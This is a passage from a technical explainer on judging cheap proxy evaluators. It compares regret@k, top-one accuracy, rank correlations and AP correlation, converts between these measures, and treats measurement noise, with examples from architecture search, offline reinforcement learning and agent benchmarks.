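An evaluator may also rank well on one outcome and poorly on another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three robot policies in simulation and on a real robot, counting both successes and safety violations such as knocking over an object. The simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests in all four settings. Simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely, but only 0.09 for violations. Only two of the six differences in violation rate that the simulator showed between policies held on the real robot. One policy knocked over the same kind of object in simulation and in reality, but the number of simulated accidents did not predict the number of real ones.

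## Top-one accuracy and regret: whether the best candidate is found

A developer who will deploy only one candidate can judge a proxy by its *top-one accuracy*, the share of decisions in which its first choice is truly the best, and by its *regret*, the target score lost by following that choice. If the developer can afford to run the expensive evaluation on the proxy's top k candidates and keep the best of those, the loss is

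regret@k = best target score among all candidates − best target score among the proxy's top k.

Ordinary regret is regret@1. *Precision among the top k* is the share of the proxy's top k that belongs to the true top k.

| Measure | P | Q | S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First choice | C | A | A |
| First choice is the best | no | yes | yes |
| Regret (points) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret@2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret@3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
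| Precision among the top 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Precision among the top 3 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Choosing one of the six models at random would give an average regret of 16 points, so P's regret of 4 is small. S's regret is zero at every k, although it orders the other models badly. Its top three are A, E and D, whose average target score of 53.3 is slightly below the 54 expected from a random shortlist. Regret@3 is still zero because it depends only on the best model in the shortlist. The bad ordering does lower S's precision@3, which is 1/3 because only one of its three models is in the true top three.

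Researchers who search for network designs often report a similar measure, N@K. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) defines it as the best true rank among the proxy's top K candidates. For P, N@1 is 3 and N@2 is 2. These ranks don't show how many points the chosen candidate scores below the best one.

### Near-ties

Top-one accuracy counts P's choice of C as a failure, just as if P had chosen F, but regret is 4 points for C and 40 for F.

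The six models provide only one selection decision, so each proxy's top-one accuracy is either 0% or 100%. A developer can get more decisions from the same data by testing the proxies on each of the 20 possible groups of three models.

| Choice made by | Top-one accuracy | Average regret (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proxy P | 50% | 1.4 |
| Proxy Q | 100% | 0.0 |
| Proxy S | 50% | 10.0 |
| Random choice | 33% | 13.8 |

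P and S have the same top-one accuracy, but S loses about seven times as many points. Each of P's ten mistakes loses 2 or 4 points. S picks the best model only in the ten groups that include A, and in the other ten its pick is usually more than 15 points below the best. Its success on the full set therefore depended on A. The groups overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent decisions would.

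Regret is the better measure when differences in the target score have a clear meaning. If human graders only say which candidate is best, there are no scores to subtract, so top-one accuracy is the natural choice.

### Target scores for every plausible winner

To save money, a developer might run the long benchmark only on C and B, the two candidates P ranked highest. A, which P ranked third, would not be tested, so the best known score would be 68 and the regret from choosing C would appear to be 2 points instead of 4. Leaving out candidates can make regret look too low but never too high.

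Top-one accuracy has the same problem, but a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate decision accuracy. The developer can leave out D, E and F if other evidence already rules them out as winners. A low proxy score alone doesn't rule them out, because the study is testing whether the proxy overlooks good candidates. The most informative tests therefore come from fields where researchers have already evaluated every candidate.

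### A good overall ranking that missed the top 100

Neural architecture search, one such field, automates the choice of a network's design, often from thousands of options. Training every design would take too long, so researchers use *zero-cost proxies*, which score an untrained network in seconds. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) tested these proxies on NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of 15,625 designs for small image classifiers. Each design assigns one of five operations to each of six connections. The collection includes every design's accuracy after training on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

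Touayouch and colleagues allowed each method 200 trained designs, which for a proxy were the 200 it ranked highest. They then counted how many of the true top 100 designs were among those 200. They call this P@100, but it measures recall (the share of the best designs found), not precision (the share of the 200 that are good). They also calculated the regret of the best design trained, as a percentage of the highest accuracy in the collection.

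| How the 200 designs were chosen | CIFAR-10: top 100 found | CIFAR-10: regret | CIFAR-100: top 100 found | CIFAR-100: regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| nwot | 0 | 0.91% | 7 | 1.50% |
| Synflow | 22 | 0.00% | 36 | 0.03% |
| Ranks from all 13 proxies combined | 0 | 1.34% | 6 | 1.50% |
| Random search (average) | 1.4 | 0.66% | 1.4 | 1.66% |
| BANANAS (average) | 34.7 | 0.06% | 48.0 | 0.03% |
| ZAPS (average) | 52.3 | 0.05% | 65.8 | 0.02% |

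The proxy nwot measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. Of the 13 proxies, it had the highest Spearman correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.775, but the 200 designs it ranked highest included none of the 100 most accurate. Synflow multiplies each parameter by its gradient and adds up the results, without using any images. Its correlation was lower, between 0.68 and 0.73, but it found 22 of the 100 most accurate designs. Someone who used rank correlation to choose a proxy for finding the best designs would therefore have picked the wrong one, even if they had calculated the correlation from the accuracy of all 15,625 designs.

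The failure reduced accuracy by only about 0.9 percentage points. The best design in the collection reached 91.57% on CIFAR-10, while the best of the 200 designs selected using nwot reached about 90.7%. The best of 200 random designs reached about 91.0% on average.

Nwot was no better than chance at finding the best CIFAR-10 designs, but the evidence that it was worse is weak. A random set of 200 designs would contain none of the top 100 about 28% of the time, and the difference in regret between nwot and random search was 0.25 percentage points, about one standard deviation of the random search results. On CIFAR-100, nwot found more of the top designs than random search did, with about the same regret.

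Combining all 13 proxies did not help. Some are nearly duplicates, such as the number of parameters and the number of operations, whose rankings have a correlation of 0.996. Touayouch and colleagues argue that correlated proxies reinforce one another's errors when their ranks are combined.

Their own method, ZAPS, first trains 50 varied designs and uses the results to learn how accuracy depends on the proxies and on a design's structure. It then chooses the other 150 in two batches. On CIFAR-10, it found many more of the top 100 designs than BANANAS, an older search method. But the two had almost the same regret, and each found the single best design in about 78% of runs. ZAPS is therefore better than BANANAS for someone who wants many good designs, for example to check their speed or memory use later, but not for someone who needs only the most accurate one.

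The comparison between nwot and Synflow comes from a single search space, and each proxy produced only one ranking per data set. Touayouch and colleagues repeated their test of ZAPS on a second space, NAS-Bench-101, but did not report results for the single proxies there. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) calculated the same 13 proxies for 28 tasks and found that none did well on all of them. It also notes that only 6,466 of the 15,625 designs in NAS-Bench-201 are structurally distinct. The top 100 probably includes several copies of some designs, so Synflow's 22 successes are not all independent.

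### How the top can go wrong

The 15,625 designs form about 122 million pairs. Suppose a proxy ranked every design correctly, except that it put designs 101 to 300 ahead of the top 100. The proxy's top 200 would contain none of the true top 100, but only 20,000 pairs would be in the wrong order, and Kendall's tau would be 0.9997. Regret would be only the difference between the best design and the 101st. A rank correlation over thousands of candidates therefore depends very little on how the proxy ranks the best hundred.

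Real proxies may fail to distinguish the best candidates because they mostly measure network size. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) cites earlier findings that many zero-cost proxies are strongly biased towards networks with more parameters. If larger networks are usually more accurate, such a proxy can separate small, poor designs from large, good ones, but it will be of little help in choosing between two large ones. But this can't fully explain the results from ZAPS, because the same earlier work describes Synflow as essentially a smooth parameter counter.

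Synflow can also do badly when picking a single design. In *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023) recorded the accuracy of each proxy's first choice on NAS-Bench-201. On CIFAR-100, the best design reached 73.5%, the design with the most parameters reached 71.1%, and Synflow's choice reached only 62.2%. Synflow's regret was therefore 11.3 points, compared with almost none when Touayouch and colleagues trained its top 200 designs. The two studies calculated the proxy separately, so differences in the code may explain part of the gap. But the results are compatible, since a shortlist of 200 can include the best design even if the proxy's first choice is poor.

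Li, Hoang and colleagues also show why it is important to include a simple baseline. They compared the proxies' first choices on two search spaces, with two data sets each. In three of the four cases, choosing the design with the most parameters beat every more elaborate proxy.

### Correlation among the best candidates

Calculating a rank correlation only for the best candidates makes it more relevant. Li, Hoang and colleagues did this for the 5% of designs with the highest true accuracy. For most proxies, including the number of parameters, the correlation was much lower among these designs than among all designs.

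Some of this drop is expected because the best candidates tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. A fairer test compares how well the evaluator ranks the best candidates with how well it ranks a similar number of others, as Mathur and colleagues did with translation systems.

*A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) compares rankings of search engines from a full set of relevance judgments with rankings from smaller, cheaper sets. The data came from TREC, an annual evaluation in which people judge whether the documents that each system finds are relevant. When the judges considered only each system's first result for each query, the ranking of systems had a tau of 0.733 with the full ranking. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, so the cheap evaluation put most pairs of top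 systems in the wrong order. With the first six results, tau was still only 0.156 among the ten best, although it was 0.898 overall, close to the 0.9 that researchers in the field often treated as showing that two rankings were effectively equivalent.

Restricting the correlation in this way requires many candidates. The top 5% of NAS-Bench-201 is about 780 designs, but the top 5% of the 25 data recipes in *DataDecide* is a single recipe, which leaves nothing to rank. A study would need 200 candidates to have ten in the top 5%. In the running example, the top half is A, B and C, which form only three pairs. On those three models, tau is −1 for P, 1 for Q and 0.33 for S, and swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.67.

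### Giving more weight to the top

Yilmaz and colleagues proposed a coefficient that uses all the candidates but gives more weight to mistakes near the top. They called it *AP correlation*, after average precision, a common measure of search results. The calculation takes four steps:

1. List the candidates in the proxy's order.
2. For each candidate except the first, find the share of candidates above it that are truly better.
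3. Average these shares.
4. Multiply the average by two and subtract one, so that a perfect ranking scores 1 and a reversed one −1.

If C(i) is the number of candidates correctly placed above the one in position i, then

AP correlation = [2 / (n − 1)] × Σ C(i) / (i − 1) − 1, with i running from 2 to n.

For P, which orders the models C, B, A, D, E, F, the shares are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the AP correlation is 0.2. The table also includes a ranking that makes the same kind of mistake at the bottom.

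| Order of the models | Kendall's tau | AP correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| C, B, A, D, E, F (proxy P) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C, F, E, D | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| A, E, D, C, B, F (proxy S) | 0.20 | 0.23 |

If mistakes are spread evenly through the ranking, tau and AP correlation are equal on average. An AP correlation well below tau therefore usually means mistakes are concentrated near the top. In another of the TREC examples, the cheap evaluation counted a document as relevant only if one particular system had found it. Tau was 0.954 but AP correlation was 0.864, and the system that the cheap evaluation ranked first was actually eleventh best.

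AP correlation still ignores the size of the differences between scores. It rates S slightly above P, although P's mistakes at the top involve gaps of at most 4 points. *Pearson Rank* (Gao, Bagdouri and Oard, 2016) proposes a coefficient that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and to larger gaps. *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) criticizes ordinary rank correlations for ignoring whether score differences are statistically significant, and proposes measures that take this into account.

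The extra weight also makes the result depend on very few comparisons. The comparison between the proxy's first and second choices counts as much as all the comparisons involving its last choice combined. If Q had swapped A and B, which are only 2 points apart, its AP correlation would have fallen from 1 to 0.6, while tau would have fallen only to 0.87. With few candidates, a small random change in one score could cause a drop this large. A significance test would need the coefficient's sampling distribution, which Yilmaz and colleagues left to future work.

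The formula requires a definite order, so it also needs a rule for ties. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, average the coefficient over all possible orders of the tied candidates. A proxy that gives every candidate the same score then gets zero, as an uninformative proxy should.

### Regret in offline reinforcement learning

Regret@k has been a common measure for several years in offline reinforcement learning, where researchers train policies (rules for choosing actions) entirely from recorded data. Developers may be unable to try every trained policy on a real robot or with real patients, so they use the recorded data to estimate each policy's value, the total reward it would earn.

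In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies per task, using three algorithms with many settings. They measured each policy's actual value by running it in simulation for 100 episodes, then compared the estimated values with the measured ones using Spearman's rho, absolute error and regret@k. Regret@k assumes that a developer's final tests of the top k policies are accurate enough to identify the best one.

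The estimates produced during training were too high on every task. On the hardest tasks, which involved controlling a simulated human body, the algorithm that seemed to produce the best policy was actually the worst. Re-estimating the values with a separate procedure reduced the overestimation. For the two algorithms that stay closer to the recorded behaviour, the new estimates had a rho above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. These algorithms had produced 64 and 128 policies per task, so testing five of an algorithm's policies was often enough to find one almost as good as its best.

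*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three measures in a public benchmark. It rescales the values for each task so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, which makes regret comparable across tasks. On this scale, P's regret in the running example would be 4/40, or 0.1.

Which estimation method was best depended on the measure. On one of the benchmark's two collections of tasks, fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to predict a policy's future reward, had the lowest absolute error and the lowest regret@1. But importance sampling, which reweights the recorded outcomes by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, had a higher rank correlation. Fu and colleagues also found that another version of fitted Q-evaluation sometimes greatly overestimated poor policies. Such errors are especially harmful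 when choosing the best policy, because a single bad policy with a very high estimate can rank first.

Later studies, such as *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025), still report all three measures. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) argues that none of them captures the risk of testing a shortlist that contains bad policies. This risk matters when the tests involve real patients or customers. P and S both have a regret@3 of zero, but the worst model in P's top three scores 66 and the worst in S's scores 40.

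The paper's proposed measure, SharpeRatio@k, is the improvement of the shortlist's best policy over the policy already in use, divided by the standard deviation of the values in the shortlist. With k = 3, P's ratio would be nearly eight times S's. The software library *SCOPE-RL* (2023) also reports the worst and average values in the shortlist. These are easier to interpret than the ratio, which becomes very large whenever the shortlisted policies are almost equally good, even if the best is only slightly better than the policy in use.

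## Why the measures give different verdicts on the same proxy

Each of the three proxies in the running example comes first, or ties for first, on at least one measure.

| Measure | P | Q | S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAE (points) | 1.0 | 25.5 | 12.7 |
| R-squared of the raw scores | 0.987 | −2.51 | 0.05 |
| Squared correlation | 0.987 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Decision accuracy | 80% | 100% | 60% |
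| First choice is the best | no | yes | yes |
| Regret (points) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

### What one result guarantees about another

If a proxy predicts every target score exactly, it also ranks the candidates correctly and picks the best one. If no prediction is off by more than m points, the errors can change the gap between two candidates by at most 2m. The proxy will therefore correctly order every pair more than 2m points apart, and its regret can't exceed 2m. P's largest error is 3 points, so its regret can be at most 6, and it is actually 4.

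A low MAE guarantees much less, because most of the error may fall on two candidates. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compares a set of 100 predictions that are all off by 2 points with a second set of 100, of which 95 are off by 0.5 and five by 30. The MAEs are almost equal, at 2.000 and 1.975, but the RMSEs are 2.0 and 6.7. If each prediction were for a different candidate, regret could be at most 4 points in the first set. In the second, it could reach 60 if the best candidate's prediction were 30 points too low and another's 30 too high.

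A proxy that ranks every candidate correctly will always pick the right winner and the right shortlist of any length, but its scores can still be inaccurate, as Q shows. Even one ranking error can change the winner. If a proxy reverses one of the 15 pairs among six candidates, its decision accuracy is 93%, but it picks the wrong winner if that pair is the top two.

A proxy can pick the right winner and still rank the candidates poorly and have high error. S correctly picks A, but it orders 6 of the 15 pairs wrongly and has an MAE of 12.7 points.

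A high R-squared guarantees none of these things among close candidates. P has an R-squared of 0.987 and still ranks A, B and C in reverse order. A correlation of exactly 1 guarantees a perfect order, but the predictions can still be off by any amount. *Performance metrics in machine learning* includes a biased predictor with a correlation of 1.00 and an R-squared of −5.136.

### Conversions for normally distributed scores

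Guarantees cover the worst case. To estimate one measure from another in a typical case, a developer has to assume something about how the scores are distributed. The usual assumption is that proxy and target scores are jointly normal, so that a scatter plot of them forms an oval cloud, densest in the middle. If their correlation is r, then

- Kendall's tau = (2/π) arcsin r
- decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

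*The Climate Extended Risk Model (CERM)* (2021) uses the formula for tau to model financial risk and calls it Greiner's equality. The formula can be derived by comparing two candidates. The difference in their proxy scores and the difference in their target scores also have correlation r, and two zero-mean normal variables with correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

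*Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) gives the same formula relating tau to r for all elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and others with more extreme values. Tau depends only on order, so the formula can also work for a curved relationship if r is calculated from scores transformed to remove the curve.

Expected regret has a simple formula too. Let σ be the standard deviation of the target scores, and let Mₙ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of n candidates is then σMₙ above the average, in expectation. The candidate with the highest proxy score is Mₙ standard deviations above average on the proxy, but only rσMₙ above average on the target. The difference is

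expected regret = (1 − r) σMₙ.

The table applies these formulas to ten candidates whose target scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (M₁₀ is 1.54).

| r | Squared correlation | Kendall's tau | Decision accuracy | Expected regret (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 67% | 7.7 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 75% | 4.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 80% | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 86% | 1.5 |
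| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90% | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.2 |

Even when r is 0.90 (a squared correlation of 0.81), the proxy puts one pair in seven in the wrong order. Raising r to 0.99 cuts expected regret tenfold but the share of wrong pairs only about threefold. The remaining mistakes are mostly between candidates with similar scores, so each one adds little regret.

### Conversions for a known gap

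A developer comparing two particular candidates needs a different calculation. Suppose that the proxy's errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The difference between two errors then has a standard deviation of s√2, so the proxy correctly orders two candidates that are d points apart with probability

Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. With s = 3 and d = 2, this is Φ(0.47), or 68%. With d = 10 it is Φ(2.36), or 99%.

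The formula can estimate accuracy at a given distance when a paper reports it only for pairs at least that far apart. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports 92.1% accuracy for all pairs at least five points apart, many of them much further apart. If the method's errors were normally distributed, the median error of 4.6 points would imply an s of about 6.8. The method would then correctly order only about 70% of pairs exactly five points apart, or 77% if one of the two scores were already known.

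The same errors also produce different rank correlations depending on how spread out the candidates' target scores are. With s = 3, a proxy correctly orders 94% of all pairs if the target scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, but 75% if the standard deviation is 3 points.

### When errors cluster at the top

The conversions work poorly on P and Q. The next table compares each proxy's results with those the formulas predict from its correlation and the six models' standard deviation of 16.6 points.

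| Proxy | r | Decision accuracy, predicted | Actual | Regret, predicted | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 0.993 | 96% | 80% | 0.1 | 4 |
| Q | 0.81 | 80% | 100% | 4.0 | 0 |
| S | 0.38 | 62% | 60% | 13.1 | 0 |

P does much worse than predicted because all its errors are at the top, where the candidates are close together. Q does better than predicted because its curved relationship with the target lowers r. S's decision accuracy is close to the prediction, but its regret isn't, because the formula gives an average over many sets of candidates and S happened to pick the best candidate in this set.

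With more candidates, the regret formula depends even more on the extreme top of the distribution, where there is little data to check the assumption of normality. In Touayouch and colleagues' data, nwot had a rank correlation of 0.775, but its top 200 network designs included none of the 100 most accurate. If the designs had followed a normal distribution, a correlation that high would have put almost half of those 100 in the top 200.

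The formula for a known gap assumes that s is the same for every candidate. If s is 3 points overall but 6 among the leaders, the chance of correctly ordering two leaders 2 points apart is 59%, not 68%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If the errors of two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, they partly cancel, and the chance at s = 3 rises to 75%. P's RMSE of 1.7 would imply a 95% chance of ordering A and C correctly, but P scores A too low and C too high, so its errors add up instead of cancelling.

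A proxy may also be less accurate for one kind of candidate, whatever the candidate's rank. *Kendall Correlation Coefficient for non-Identically Distributed Variables* (2026) extends the formula for tau to this case by averaging the two candidates' correlations in each pair. Suppose half the candidates are familiar models with a correlation of 0.95, and the other half are a new type with a correlation of 0.3. The proxy would correctly order 90% of pairs of familiar models, 71% of mixed pairs and 60% of pairs of new models. The overall figure is 73%, close to the 71% that the simple formula gives for the average correlation of 0.625. But the simple formula would greatly overstate the proxy's accuracy in choosing between two new models.

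### PACE: the lowest error and the lowest rank correlation

*PACE* (Song et al., July 2026) predicts agent benchmark scores from 100 short questions, and the measures conflict sharply in its results for 14 models. It covers SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. In GAIA, agents research questions using the web and other tools. SWE-bench Multimodal adds images such as screenshots to the software problems. In SWT-bench, agents write tests that reproduce a reported bug.

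For each benchmark, *PACE* selects two lists of questions. The first contains the questions whose results have the strongest rank correlation, positive or negative, with the benchmark scores of the models used for fitting. For the second, *PACE* also gives weight to how much of the variation in results across the whole pool each question accounts for. A separate regression on each list predicts the benchmark score, and *PACE* takes a weighted average of the two predictions. Because a benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, its scores are uncertain. Song and colleagues therefore fit the regressions to 300 versions of each score, each computed from a random resample of the tasks.

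The results below come from leave-one-out tests.

| Agent benchmark | MAE (points) | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

*PACE* predicts SWE-bench Verified best by MAE but worst by every other measure. SWT-bench has more than twice the MAE but the highest share of correctly ordered pairs. The averages in the paper's abstract don't show these differences.

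The pair figures come from the separate regression for predicting winners, not from the predicted scores. They compare a new model with a familiar one, so they can't be calculated from the correlations. Lasso, a standard regression method that Song and colleagues tested for comparison, had a rho of only 0.15 on SWE-bench Verified, but a pair predictor trained on the questions Lasso selected put 72% of pairs in the right order.

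### Does spread explain the conflict?

One possible explanation is that the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified are close together, which would make them easy to estimate but hard to rank. Song and colleagues don't publish the spread of those scores, but their other results let us test this explanation.

Lasso had almost no ability to rank the models on SWE-bench Verified, yet its predictions were off by an average of 2.82 points (MAE). On SWT-bench, it ranked the models much better (rho = 0.70), but its MAE was larger, at 7.77 points.

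The spread of the target scores can also be estimated from the MAE and Pearson's r. If the errors are normal, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the MAE. If the regression is also well calibrated, meaning its errors are unrelated to its predictions, dividing that standard deviation by √(1 − r²) gives the standard deviation of the target scores. For SWE-bench Verified, the result is 2.62/0.79, or 3.3 points. The last two columns are calculated from these estimates using the earlier formulas.

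| Agent benchmark | Estimated spread (standard deviation, points) | Pairs 5 points apart in the right order | Expected regret among 14 models (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA | 11.6 | 69% | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 91% | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 4.7 | 90% | 1.6 |
| SWT-bench | 10.3 | 71% | 3.8 |

If these estimates are about right, *PACE* distinguishes two models with a given gap better on SWE-bench Verified than on SWT-bench. It still gets more pairs wrong on SWE-bench Verified because more of the gaps there are small. Choosing the model with the highest predicted score would also lose fewer points on SWE-bench Verified, although a random choice would lose only about 5.6 points there, compared with 17.5 on SWT-bench.

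The estimates depend on the same correlations they are meant to explain, so they need checking against other results. The paper also reports how well *PACE* fits all 14 models when none is held out, and those figures imply spreads of 13.2, 3.4, 4.7 and 11.4 points, in the same order. Lasso with its strongest penalty provides another check, because it probably gives every question zero weight and predicts the mean. Its error averaged 7.49 points over the four benchmarks, reasonably close to the 6.4 to 7.0 that the estimated spreads imply for predicting the mean. These figures also mean that *PACE* roughly halves the error of predicting without a proxy.

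If spread is the explanation, the same change in error should affect the ranking more where scores are close together. Song and colleagues also ran *PACE* without the resampled scores. Adding them cut the MAE by almost the same amount on GAIA (0.68 points) and SWE-bench Verified (0.66), but raised rho by 0.08 on GAIA and 0.28 on SWE-bench Verified.

Outside evidence is mostly consistent with this. The target scores come from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs all models with the same agent software. When OpenHands launched the index in January 2026, it described only a small gap on SWE-bench Verified between Claude Opus 4.5 and several rivals that are also in the *PACE* study. Three months later, Michelini and Neubig wrote in *The OpenHands Index* that SWE-bench was competitive, with many good results, while Claude won by a wide margin in software testing, the category that uses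 SWT-bench. On another SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, seven of the 14 models scored between 71.4% and 76.8%, but those seven were all in its top ten, so they understate the spread of the full set.

*SWE-Touch* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because MiniMax M2.5 solved 75.7% of tasks in its test on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-Coder-480B only 57.2%. Both models are in the *PACE* study. If Qwen was as far behind on the OpenHands Index, the standard deviation of the scores there would be above 4 points, even with the other 13 models tied. One badly predicted outlier would also lower Pearson's r more than rho, and r is lower than rho in the SWE-bench Verified results.

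SWE-bench Multimodal is also hard to explain by spread alone. Its MAE is nearly the same as SWE-bench Verified's and its estimated spread is only 1.4 times as wide, but its rho is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for Verified. The wider spread could account for most of the difference in Pearson's r. The rest of the difference in rho may be chance, since each correlation comes from only 14 models. Spread is probably the main reason the measures conflict, and the models' individual target scores would show whether it is.

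Spread can't explain conflicts on a single benchmark, where every method predicts the same target scores. On GAIA, ridge regression had a higher MAE than *PACE* (7.10 points against 5.77) but the same rho, and it put more pairs in the right order (86.3% against 83.3%). The measures also conflict when the number of questions changes. Averaged over the four benchmarks, MAE and rho were best with 400 questions, but pair accuracy was best with 500. Going from 25 questions to 100 improved the MAE from 4.02 to 3.80 points but worsened rho from 0.83 to 0.81. Differences this small could easily be chance.

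Other researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which measure to trust when scores are closely bunched. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) evaluates predictions of questionnaire scores on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives little weight to correlation, because scores that vary little can produce a weak correlation even when errors are small. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) tests automatic graders on 195 counselling sessions and finds rank correlation informative but not MAE. Its main grader's MAE was only 0.07 to 0.17 rating points lower than that of a constant prediction. Measuring error suits someone who needs the scores themselves, while rank correlation suits someone who needs a ranking.

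### Lower error with the same ranking

Improving a proxy can also reduce its error without changing the order of any two candidates. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether proposed changes to Meta's recommendation models, such as a new input or a different network structure, would help at full scale. Each change is a candidate, and its target score is how much it alters the full model's error in predicting clicks or conversions (actions such as purchases). The proxy is the same difference measured on a smaller model trained on less data.

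The researchers tested seven changes on the larger of Meta's two models. They compared the small model's raw result with a prediction from a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method used here to estimate where the small model's training curve will level off. The table gives errors as multiples of the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

| Outcome | MAE, raw | MAE, curve fitted | Spearman's rho, raw | Spearman's rho, curve fitted |
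|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clicks, first measure | 2.15 | 0.70 | 0.607 | 0.714 |
| Clicks, second measure | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.643 | 0.714 |
| Conversions | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

For conversions, the error fell by 10% while rho stayed at 0.714. The error can change by any amount, but rho can change only when candidates swap ranks, and with seven candidates it moves in steps of about 0.04. The 10% improvement is uncertain because the paper gives a margin of about ±0.5 for both errors.

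Near-ties affect the ranking here too. On Meta's smaller model, the raw proxy had a rho of 0.755 over 14 changes, but 1.0 over the six whose true effect was larger than the variation between runs. Wesanekar and colleagues exclude the other eight when they claim a perfect ranking. Leaving them out is reasonable for deciding which large effects to pursue, but a developer doesn't know in advance which changes have large effects.

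They also tested four public models for predicting clicks, each with six ways of making the model or its training data smaller. On one model, DLRM, halving both the training data and the number of rows in its lookup tables gave an error of 4.57 times the variation between runs. Correcting the results with a straight line cut this to 0.92 but left rho at 0.483. Rho was unchanged in all 24 combinations, because a line with a positive slope preserves the ranking. Scaling laws in *DataDecide* likewise predicted scores to within about 3 points but ranked recipes no better than a single small model size did.

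Wesanekar and colleagues write that low error generally entails a high rank correlation, but one of their own results is an exception. On the public model DCN-v2, halving the number of table rows gave a moderate error of 0.65 after curve fitting but a rho of 0.006, no better than a random order. They suggest that a systematic bias caused this. A bias shared by all candidates would leave the order unchanged, so the errors must have differed between candidates by enough to outweigh the true gaps.

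The conflict matters when a team has to choose between proxies. *Predictable Scaling* picks the proxy with the lowest MAE. In the raw results, that proxy also had the highest rho on only one of the four public models, compared with three of the four after curve fitting. This is weak evidence, because each model had only ten test changes. A plausible explanation is that curve fitting removes some of the error that candidates share. Shared error raises MAE without changing the order of the candidates, so the MAE that remains is more closely related to ranking mistakes. A team that wants a ranking should therefore correct each proxy's scores before comparing MAEs, or compare the rankings directly.

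## Noise, small samples and the limit they set

Even a perfect proxy would disagree with some measured target scores, because a benchmark score only estimates a candidate's true performance. Suppose model A in the running example would solve 70% of all tasks of this kind and model B would solve 68%, and each is scored on 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the two models' successes are independent, B will score higher than A in about 35% of repetitions with new tasks, and a proxy that correctly ranked A higher would be counted as wrong each time.

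### How noise lowers a correlation

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in candidates' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than noise. The six target scores have a variance of 277, and about 22.5 of that comes from the choice of 100 tasks, so their reliability is 1 − 22.5/277 = 0.92. The scores of A, B and C have a variance of only 4, less than noise alone would usually produce, so they provide little evidence that the three models differ.

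The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula in 1904 for the effect of noise on a correlation, known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(proxy reliability × target reliability).

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a proxy with a true correlation of 1 would have an observed correlation of √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85, and a squared correlation of 0.72. With normally distributed scores, it would put only about 82% of pairs in the same order as their measured outcomes.

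Dividing by the square root reverses the effect, so an observed correlation of 0.68 implies a correlation of 0.68/0.85 = 0.80 between noise-free versions of both scores. But a developer will use the proxy with its noise, so it makes more sense to correct only for noise in the target, which gives 0.68/√0.8 = 0.76.

Corrected correlations can be very imprecise when reliability is low. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) applied Spearman's correction to 69 proxies for a company's profit, where the measured effects on profit had a reliability of only about 0.10. Sixteen of the corrected values were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

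### Signal and noise in benchmarks

Noise does less harm when the candidates' scores are far apart. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured both noise and spread on 30 benchmarks, using 465 language models that included those from *DataDecide*. They define

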